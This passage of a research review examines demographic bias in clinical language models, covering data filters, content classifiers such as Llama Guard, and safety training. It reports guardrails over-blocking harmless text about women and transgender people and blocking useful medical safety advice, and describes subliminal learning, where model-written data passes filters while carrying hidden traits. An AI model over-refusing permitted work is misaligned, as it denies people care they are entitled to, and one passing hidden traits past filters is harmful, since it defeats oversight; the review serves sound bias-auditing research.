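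### Does the model copy its text or add to it?

If word counts predict a model's associations only loosely, the model itself may be contributing to them. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, looked for evidence of this in ClinicalBERT, a small model from 2019. Its developers further trained BERT, an earlier general model, on hospital notes from Boston. ClinicalBERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides, rather than writing answers.

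Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, such as one about a patient who "became [MASK]" when staff tried to reposition them, and inserted eight combinations of race and gender. For each candidate word, such as "agitated" or "refused", the audit compared its probability for one group with its probability for a white man. It then checked whether the difference had the same sign as the difference in the notes:

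model difference = *P*(word | group) − *P*(word | white man)

notes difference = rate of the word in the group's notes − rate in white patients' notes

In the notes, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 7.8 times for white patients. A model that had learned this pattern should give the word a higher probability after "Black", but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. It also gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black men and women, although all of these words were at least slightly more common in Black patients' notes.

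Soetan counts 32 statistically significant results, 21 of which contradict the notes, and concludes that the model generates most of its bias itself. The published tables list only 17 significant results. Of the 16 that can be compared with the notes by race, 13 go in the opposite direction, so the tables support the general pattern but not the exact figures.

The conclusion is much less secure, because Soetan calls a result "bias amplification" when the model and the notes show opposite associations. The term normally means that a model exaggerates a difference in its data. Under Soetan's definition, a model that doubled every stereotype in the notes would count as only reflecting the notes.

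The rates for the notes also seem to come from very little text. The rates for Hispanic patients are all whole multiples of 4.17 per 10,000, as expected if the sample contained only about 2,400 words. In that case, "agitated" appeared once in the Hispanic patients' notes, and whether the model contradicted the notes depended on that one appearance.

The model may also have had no opportunity to learn the pattern from the notes. Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, so a note could count towards the rate for Black patients without containing the word "Black". BERT had also learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books before it saw any hospital notes, so an association that contradicts the notes could come from those texts. The audit is fair evidence that counting words in one part of the training text doesn't reveal what a model has learned, but weak evidence that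 models invent biases. Its results also may not apply to today's chatbots, because it tested a small fill-in-the-blank model.

Training the same model on different texts is a more direct way to find out what the text contributes. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine small models from scratch, using three designs and three texts of 89 billion tokens each. One text, called HC4, consisted almost entirely of medical and scientific literature, and the other two were general collections drawn largely from the web. The researchers then gave the models exam cases about patients in pain, with and without a demographic label, and measured the probability of each drug name. They scored each group by

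net bias = drugs made significantly more likely − drugs made significantly less likely

compared with the unlabelled patient.

All nine models responded to ethnicity, age and gender, but in different ways. For Black and Asian patients, models trained on medical literature tended to make painkillers more likely, while those trained on general text tended to make them less likely. For elderly patients, by contrast, the medical models made opioids less likely. The choice of training text therefore affects the pattern, but choosing carefully edited text does not remove the effect. Design also matters, since different designs trained on identical text gave different patterns.

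The models were small, with fewer than 180 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect that some of this sensitivity might fade in larger ones. The score also counts drugs without measuring how much each drug's probability changed. The models trained on general text gave opioids a lower probability for white patients as well as Black and Asian ones, so the score may partly reflect a response to any ethnic label, rather than to specific ones.

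### How data filters work

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, published up to 2024, to find out how developers keep harmful text out of pretraining. It identified eight strategies, three of which target harmful text directly.

The crudest filter is a list of blocked web addresses. Developers discard every page from a listed site without checking its content. The Falcon team used such a list.

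A word-list filter checks the text itself for listed words. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, whatever the context.

A toxicity classifier can take some context into account. Perspective, one of the best known, was trained on online comments that people had labelled for obscenity, insults, threats and hostility towards a group's identity. It gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and developers delete any text that scores above a threshold they choose.

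Many developers also use a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Such a filter doesn't target harmful text and removes little of it. In an experiment by Stranisci and Hardmeier, a filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

Little is known about how today's leading developers combine these methods. The survey found that recent reports describe filtering in less detail than earlier ones. For example, the report on Google's Gemma models covers it in a short, general paragraph.

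### Why the associations survive

These filters would keep a sentence like this invented one from a case report: "A 34-year-old Black woman presented with a dry cough and swollen lymph nodes." The journal's website isn't on a list of blocked addresses, the sentence contains no obscene words, and a classifier trained to find insults would find none. A careful human reviewer would keep it too, because in a real report it would be true and medically useful. The same goes for the statement that sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans.

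What might mislead a model is the number of such sentences compared with those about white patients, and a filter leaves that ratio alone unless it removes one kind more often than the other. If the text contains *B* passages about Black patients and *W* about white patients, and the filter removes a share *r* of each, the ratio afterwards is

*B*(1 − *r*) ÷ *W*(1 − *r*) = *B* ÷ *W*

so the model learns the same skew from slightly less text.

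A developer could try to correct the ratio by deleting passages. But to make the ratio of Black to white mentions in RedPajama match the US population, the developer would have to delete about 83% of the mentions of Black people near these diseases. That would leave the model with much less information about how the diseases affect Black patients. The right ratio is also unclear. Hansen and colleagues argue that no distribution is ideal for every purpose, and that matching the population could nearly erase small groups such as Pacific Islanders.

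False statements about biology are different, because a filter could in principle remove them individually. The filter would have to check medical facts, since a toxicity classifier can miss a politely worded claim that Black people have thicker skin. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that a "non-negligible portion" of the documents they examined in pretraining collections supported disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat. Even a perfect fact-checker would leave the skewed proportions in place, because the individual sentences that produce them are true.

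### What the filters remove instead

Filters can still change how often a group appears, but not in a way that corrects medical stereotypes. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 100,000 web pages each from Common Crawl, the public archive behind many training collections. They matched names in the pages to a database of known people and sorted those people by gender and by whether they were of Western or post-colonial origin, a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and recorded what share of each group's mentions the filters removed.

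| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The word list for obscenity removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. Many of the removed mentions were of actors in pornography, so developers may accept losing some of that text. But the list of hate terms also flagged the harmless phrase "married to". The filters also gave inconsistent results, with the classifier profanity-check flagging only 36% of the sentences that FastText classified as harmful.

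Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes vulnerable groups even less visible. Their figures support this for women but not consistently for people of post-colonial origin. For example, the list of obscene words removed a smaller share of the mentions of this group than of Westerners. Most of the effects are also small. The quality filters had larger effects, but they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. The study covers people well known enough to be in a database, and the researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, so it doesn't show how the losses would affect medical advice.

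Word lists may do more damage to medical text. "Sex" was one of the obscenity list's most frequent matches, so a filter that deletes every page containing a listed word would delete a page reporting how common a disease is by age and sex. A model needs that information to get its base rates right.

The best early evidence on the drawbacks of toxicity filtering comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, small even then, on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. Stricter toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions on most subjects.

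Removing the most toxic 5% of C4 lowered the models' scores on biomedical questions by 3.0%, and removing the most toxic 24% lowered them by 3.3%. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of text could explain some of the decline. It can't be the whole explanation, because a light quality filter removed 9% of the text and raised the biomedical score by 6.1%. That filter also made the models more likely to produce toxic text, even though it removed the worst-written pages.

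The loss of recognition matters for a developer who wants a model to notice bias. The models that were best at identifying toxic language had been trained on text from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed. Filtering out slurs and insults reduces overt bias but may leave a model with fewer examples of prejudice to learn from. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether such filtering also affects subtle stereotypes.

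### Traits hidden in text from other models

Text written by a language model can sometimes carry that model's traits past a filter without mentioning them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning, and first described it in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't in the right format. A "student" model trained on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The two models had to have the same starting point or closely matched ones. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), later work achieved some transfer between different models by having the teacher answer a broad range of questions. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026),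 in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also usually disappeared when they changed the instructions that came before the question. They could not check this for OpenAI's models, where the effect had been most reliable, because the company doesn't disclose how its training service works. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic and want research on more complex ones. No one appears to have published a test with a medical stereotype, so this route remains a possibility for models trained on other models' output, while skewed proportions in ordinary text are already documented.

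## Why do content classifiers pass biased medical answers?

Content classifiers can miss subtle bias because they check each answer by itself, while the bias often consists of a difference between answers. Many products already use such a classifier to block harmful answers, and a developer who can't remove the associations from the training text could try to block biased answers the same way.

### How a content classifier works

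Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, is a typical content classifier. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it is a language model that Meta trained further to classify text. It receives a list of harm categories and one conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The standard instructions in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* limit the assessment to the last message in the conversation. The classifier never receives the main model's answers about other patients.

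None of the 14 categories covers advice that differs between groups. Most of them, such as violent crime, weapons and privacy, have nothing to do with unequal care. The Hate category covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics", which include race, sex and serious disease. An answer that recommends an extra drug screen does neither. Specialized Advice covers responses that contain "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". Read literally, that includes every answer a medical assistant gives, so a hospital would have to switch the category off to keep the classifier from blocking the answers for Black and white patients alike.

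A longer description of Hate in the standard instructions also rules out content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", and developers can write their own categories. NVIDIA's published list of 23 categories includes identity hate and unauthorized advice, but not unequal treatment. IBM's Granite Guardian covers social bias, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper about a Polish classifier. A social bias category might catch a stereotyped remark, but a routine test order would still look harmless.

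Classifiers also make mistakes on the categories they are designed to detect. In Meta's tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

### Why checking single answers misses the difference

Suppose a model advises on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients with the same kind of chest pain and the same findings. For each patient, it would be defensible either to order a drug screen or to leave it out. The model recommends the screen for 300 of the Black patients and 150 of the white patients.

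All 2,000 answers are clinically acceptable. A classifier with perfect medical judgment would therefore pass them all, and Black patients would still be twice as likely to get a drug screen.

Making the classifier stricter doesn't help. If it blocks the same share of screens in both groups, the ratio stays at two to one. Blocking half, for example, would leave 150 for Black patients and 75 for white patients. The difference disappears only if the classifier blocks all 450 screens, including those for patients who had taken cocaine. Similarly, a data filter that removes the same share of each group's passages leaves the skew in the training text unchanged.

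A classifier that took race into account could block half of the Black patients' screening tests and none of the white patients', leaving 150 in each group, but it would block 150 acceptable tests. Nobody can work out that half is the right share to block without comparing the answers for many patients. The right rate might instead be 30% for everyone, which would mean that white patients get too few tests.

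When two decisions are both acceptable, no rule that looks at one answer at a time can remove the bias without also blocking acceptable care. But if the model made an unacceptable decision, such as sending home a man with an obvious heart attack, a classifier with enough medical knowledge could block that answer without comparing it with any other.

A single comparison is a poor guide to bias, so a product could not reliably filter it out by instead running every question twice, once with the patient's race swapped, and blocking answers that disagree. If the two runs are independent, the biased model's answers will disagree 36% of the time (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15), and those of an unbiased model that orders the screen for a random 15% of all patients will disagree 25.5% of the time. Telling the two models apart takes many cases, so it requires an audit rather than a filter that judges each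 answer as it comes.

### Bias that is visible in one answer

Some bias is detectable in a single answer, without comparing answers for different patients. For example, the claim that Black people have thicker skin is false whoever the patient is. A better classifier could be trained to recognize and block this claim, as well as remarks that patients of some group exaggerate their pain.

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* has separate rating forms for judging a single answer and for judging the answers to two questions that differ only in the patient's identity or circumstances. The researchers list six kinds of bias, and some are easier to recognise in a single answer than others. A rater can usually recognise stereotyped language in one answer, but generally needs two answers to notice that a model explains the symptoms of malaria well to one group and poorly to another.

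Even for single answers, reviewers may not agree on the labels needed to train a classifier. On one mixed set of questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of the answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2, while health equity specialists found it in 22.0%. The two groups' rates were much closer on questions designed to provoke bias. A classifier trained on the physicians' labels would probably pass some answers that the specialists would reject.

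The remark about medication adherence in the chest-pain example is a borderline case. A classifier could flag it as an unsupported assumption, but adherence is also sensible to check. If the remark is acceptable for any patient, the bias again lies in how often the model makes it about each group.

### Tests on stereotypes

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested how well various models recognise biased text. They combined twelve English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased. The models included Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of Llama Guard 4, and DeBERTa, a smaller and older language model that they trained for this task. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

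| Type of text | Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | Trained DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | HateXplain | 90 | 91 |
| Toxic text written by AI | ToxiGen | 84 | 83 |
| Stereotypes | StereoSet | 36 | 77 |
| Stereotyped answers to questions | BBQ | 17 | 95 |
| Gender and occupation | WinoBias, first part | under 1 | 92 |

Across the whole collection of datasets, Llama Guard 3 missed 36% of the biased texts, compared with 5% for the trained model, DeBERTa. Of the four datasets of hateful or toxic text, it did about as well as DeBERTa on the two in the table, but scored about 80 on ImplicitHate and SBIC, where DeBERTa scored close to 100. It was much worse than DeBERTa on most of the stereotype datasets. Its usual category list can't be the only reason for the gap, because the researchers gave it a definition of the biases to look for and ten labelled examples with each text.

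The trained model would probably do worse on other datasets. Its training used different texts from the same twelve datasets it was tested on, and it scored a perfect 100 on one of them, which suggests that it had learned that dataset's sentence patterns. It also flagged 22.5% of the unbiased texts. Some of the texts that Llama Guard 3 passed may not deserve blocking. A sentence in which the nurse is a woman is harmless by itself, and becomes part of a stereotype only if nurses are nearly always women across many texts.

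In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction. They trained Microsoft's Phi-4 on ten datasets of hateful, sexist and ordinary text. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on a similar measure, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both passed a post whose writer distrusted female football commentators. However, some of the human labels are doubtful. For example, one text labelled unsafe is a confession to having eaten yellow snow as a child. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean worse judgment.

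In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025), the bias was in the model's reasoning, with no stereotyped statement for a classifier to detect. The model had to use clues to work out, for example, which person had which occupation. The puzzles had the same logic in two versions, one with a correct solution that matched gender stereotypes and one with a solution that reversed them. On puzzles with four people and three categories, Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the stereotype-related column needed an average of 1.24 swaps to correct when the solution was stereotypical and 1.47 when it was not.

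The researchers then gave Llama Guard 4 the larger puzzles and the model's solutions, and told it to look for implicit bias. It flagged one or two in each set of 504 stereotypical or reversed puzzles, and none of the neutral ones. All the flagged puzzles were about health conditions, and the classifier labelled them as defamation instead of hate.

Jahara and colleagues correctly conclude that current guardrails fail to capture implicit bias in almost every category, but most of the solutions contained nothing for the classifier to detect. A solution that makes Alice the nurse may be correct, and if it is wrong, it looks like any other mistake in logic. The bias appears only as a higher error rate in one set of puzzles than in the other, just as the bias in the drug-screen example appears only in the totals, so even a much better classifier might not have flagged many more solutions.

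### Text that guardrails flag without good reason

Classifiers can miss subtle bias and still block harmless text about the groups it affects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four data filters and three guardrails (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) on sentences from the web archive Common Crawl. It compared the results for different groups. The table shows the share of sentences each guardrail flagged.

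| Group mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19% | 31% | 42% |
| Women | 30% | 43% | 57% |
| Cisgender people | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Transgender people | 38% | 48% | 68% |

The guardrails' verdicts also tended to match those of a simple list of obscene words. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was about 0.5 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The guardrails agreed less with the other three filters.

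These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the comparison used only sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. The sentences about women and men also differed in more than gender. If the archive has more pornography about women, even a guardrail that responded only to sexual content would flag sentences about women more often. The most extreme result may have a similar explanation. Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but 99% of those sentences contained a word on the obscenity list. A fairer test would use counterfactual pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

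Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often guardrails are wrong. One of the sentences described how a doctor scrapes rough skin to examine a wart. A data filter flagged it and Qwen3Guard marked it as controversial under "Unethical Acts", but Llama Guard and MD-Judge passed it.

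If guardrails respond to medical questions in the same way, they could add bias. A transgender patient who asks about a side effect of hormone treatment might get a refusal more often than another patient asking about the same drug. The audit did not test this, because its sentences came from web pages, not from patients or medical models.

### Medical tests of content classifiers

None of these tests used medical answers, and existing medical tests mostly concern other dangers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four guardrails with 1,100 dangerous medical queries. The queries fall into ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and illegal organ harvesting, but none covers unequal treatment. The guardrails prevented some harmful answers, but in doing so they often blocked useful safety advice.

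*CARES* (2025), a safety test for medical models, has a category called "Discrimination and Healthcare Bias". Its harmful prompts openly request help with discrimination, such as advice on how a hospital could exclude LGBTQ patients without being sued. Blocking every such prompt would show only that a classifier can recognise overt bias. Another set of questions, PatientSafetyBench, includes discrimination as one of its five kinds of risk, but *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses it to score the answers of medical models, not to test classifiers.

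The most relevant medical test, *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), measures whether classifiers take the patient into account when judging prescriptions. Ibuprofen, for example, is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with damaged kidneys. *MedGuardBench* contains 5,001 generated prescriptions for 87 common drugs, each with a profile of the patient's age, illnesses, allergies and other medicines. The classifier had to decide whether the drug was safe for that person.

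Without further training, the original Llama Guard flagged only 0.3% of the unsafe prescriptions. Llama Guard 2 flagged 97% of them, but also 80% of the safe ones. After training on examples with patient profiles, both classified about 90% of prescriptions correctly, even for drugs that were not in the training examples. Across six models, including the profiles in training rather than leaving them out raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points.

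A classifier can therefore learn to judge whether an answer suits a particular patient, which would help it catch biased advice that is also unsafe. But if a model gave Black patients the weaker of two safe painkillers, the classifier would still pass each prescription. A profile could even introduce a new bias if the classifier learned to treat the same prescription as riskier for one group without a medical reason. Khosravi and colleagues did not test for that.

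No one appears to have published a test that gives content classifiers biased answers to ordinary medical questions. Such a test would be useful for false biology and loaded wording, because nobody knows how much of either current classifiers catch. For cases like the drug screen, a better score would be a bad sign, because a classifier could only get it by blocking answers that recommend acceptable care.

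## What does safety training do to the associations?

Safety training changes a model's answers, so it might remove the associations that data filters miss. In experiments so far, training with human feedback has greatly reduced openly prejudiced statements. Its effect on associations that appear only indirectly is much less clear, and in one comparison they became stronger.

### Dialect before and after human feedback

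The best-known early evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speaker's character. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" after each version.

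The adjectives most closely tied to the dialect were negative in all five models tested, which were released between 2019 and 2023. Further tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text indicated that the models weren't just reacting to non-standard writing.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback had changed. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists each model's five strongest associations.

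| Subject of the prompt | GPT-3, without feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Speakers of African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

After safety training, the average association with people explicitly described as African American rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for dialect speakers went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

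The comparison used nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement. GPT-3.5 also had newer training text than GPT-3, so feedback wasn't the only difference. The contrast between the two rows is still hard to dismiss, because whatever OpenAI changed transformed one and left the other about as negative as before.

### Why feedback can leave an association in place

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common collections of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. The mathematics of feedback training helps explain why this matters. In its standard form, the training maximises the average rating of the model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result for two possible answers *A* and *B* to the same prompt is

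new odds of *A* over *B* = old odds × e^((rating of *A* − rating of *B*) ÷ β)

If raters strongly prefer *B*, the odds of *A* fall sharply, as should happen to an answer claiming that men like this patient usually take drugs. But if raters consider both answers equally good, the exponent is zero and the odds stay the same. A model that ordered drug screens twice as often for Black patients would keep doing so, because each answer is acceptable by itself.

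Real training only approximates this ideal. A model also generalises from the answers people rated to answers they never saw, so an association could weaken or strengthen in ways the formula doesn't predict.

### The word-association test

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, created a more general way to bring out such associations. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, "flower" and "pleasant" share a key. For a language model, the prompt instead gives a list of words and tells the model to write one of two labels after each. The score is

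bias = share of label *A*'s words that fit the stereotype + share of label *B*'s words that fit the stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and −1 means every choice reverses it. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" after each of 14 school subjects. It wrote "boy" after five of the seven sciences and "girl" after five of the seven humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

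Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all trained with human feedback, and found bias on 19 of 21 topics. Most of it matched the usual stereotypes, but on sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. Ordinary tests had suggested that GPT-4 was nearly free of bias. For example, when a question about two people did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

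Bai and colleagues didn't compare any model before and after safety training, so their study shows that trained models have racial associations but not what the training did to those associations. The associations were strongest for the words "black" and "dark", weaker for African and Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

### Why training might strengthen an association

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Aligned but Blind* using Llama 3 70B, which Meta publishes as a base model and as a version with further training after the same pretraining. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed, for instance, that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to match the words itself.

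| Type of prompt | Base model | After further training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Safety training may not explain all of this change. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so guessing could partly explain why its explicit result is so close to 50%. Meta's further training taught the model to carry out tasks as well as to avoid offensive answers, and a model that does a word test more reliably will also show any leaning it has more consistently.

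Sun and colleagues propose a different cause. They think the trained model interprets "black" and "white" in the word test as colours, so the safeguards it learned for questions about race don't apply. The answers fit this explanation. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the trained model's implicit bias barely changed, at 93.6%. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the bias fell to 38.5%. Because that is below 50%, the model linked the Black names with negative words less often than it did the white names.

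The researchers then examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word test into a new prompt, in place of a placeholder word, and asked whether that word referred to race or colour. They measured how much this changed the probability of each answer:

race-blindness = change in *P*(colour) − change in *P*(race)

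The trained model scored 0.188, nearly the same as when the original prompt was openly about colours (0.189). With names it scored −0.345, which indicates that it represented the names in terms of race. The base model stayed close to zero in all three cases.

To test whether the trained 8B model's interpretation of "black" and "white" causes the bias, Sun and colleagues replaced its activations for the two words during the word test with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32. Further training on 431 examples in which the words referred to race reduced biased answers to 42.4%.

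These results are good evidence that how the model interprets the words matters, but weaker evidence that recognising race activates a safeguard. Anything that made the answers more random would also move them towards 50%. The 8B model's safeguards were poor to begin with, since it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts. The training examples also discussed discrimination, so they may have taught the model both to interpret the words and to be careful about race.

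If the explanation is right, it also changes what the 91.4% means, because a model that reads "black" as a colour may pair it with "awful" based on how people write about darkness, not Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is defensible for text that people will read, but an association that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black patient worse.

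The result may not apply to medical notes that state the patient's race. "A 44-year-old Black man" clearly refers to race, so the test with names is probably a better guide to such notes than the one with ambiguous words. The few differences that Young and Matthews found in their pain audit also favoured Black patients. Safeguards that depend on recognising race would be more likely to fail when a note only hints at it, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

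### Refusals and the form of the question

A model may refuse one question but answer another that involves the same stereotype. In an example from *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model won't choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar, a member of a lower caste in India, to lead a temple committee. But it will pick "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about who was "considered pure and sacred".

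The researchers, from the company Enkrypt AI, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias and seven tasks, from openly choosing between two people to finishing a sentence. For each task they calculated the refusal rate and a stereotype score, which is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. A score of 0.5 means no overall leaning.

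The scores depended heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 when judging which of two sentences was more plausible, so it usually went against the stereotype. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when choosing between people and 0.574 when completing sentences.

According to the abstract, models counter stereotypes in explicit tests and reproduce them in implicit ones, but the detailed results don't consistently support this. The models averaged 0.98 on choosing between people, one of the most explicit tasks, and 0.815 on completing sentences. The order stays the same when refusals are counted. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the prompts about choosing between people, so it could have given a stereotypical answer to as many as 77% of them, compared with 56% for sentence completion.

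Kumar and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to safety training, but they didn't test any model before and after that training. The safer conclusion is that a good score on one kind of question is weak evidence of how a model will answer another.

Their results on refusals may matter more for medicine. In the fill-in-the-blank prompts about race, models refused 13.6% of those with a negative description and only 3.4% of those with a positive one. For social class, they rarely refused either kind (1.3% and 0.5%). A model that refuses to call a Black patient unreliable but readily calls a white patient reliable still ranks the white patient as more reliable.

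### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers can greatly reduce its association score, but not in every model. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to four model families, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

| Model family | Standard score | Score with reasoning |
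|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The scores for GPT and Claude fell by more than two-thirds, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The Claude result is stronger evidence of reasoning's effect than the GPT result because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT they compared two different models, which may also differ in their safety training. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

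Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words such as "restore" and "cause", which people rate as neutral but which tend to appear near good or bad things. Reasoning did not significantly change the scores for these words in any model family. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may instead help some models apply the values they learned in later training.

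The differences between stereotypes fit this suggestion. The score fell most for the link between race and guilt, a well-known stereotype, and hardly at all for skin tone, where "light" and "dark" have many meanings unrelated to people. Safeguards would work better when the model detects that a question is about a social group, as in Sun and colleagues' explanation. But Apsel and Jones did not analyse the models' written reasoning, and they warn that a lower score on this test might not mean less bias elsewhere.

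Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found a smaller reduction on a medical version of the test. The average score was 0.32 for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 0.47 for its standard model. The researchers call the benefit an illusion because the bias remained and the written reasoning sometimes justified it, for example by stating that a patient group had historically shown lower compliance. A reduction of about a third is still worth having if it carries over to medical decisions. Reasoning doesn't remove all bias, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still invented sets of patients with a skewed racial mix.

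### A model that won't guess a patient's sex

A model can avoid guessing a patient's sex and still give different diagnoses for men and women. In the study by Tsintsiper and colleagues, ChatGPT never guessed the sex when it was allowed to abstain. But when the researchers stated the sex, its lists of likely diagnoses differed between men and women more often than any other model's. The table gives the results at the middle randomness setting.

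| Model | Declined to guess the sex | Male and female lists contained different diagnoses | Average overlap of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 100% | 78% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 58% | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 58% | 0.74 |

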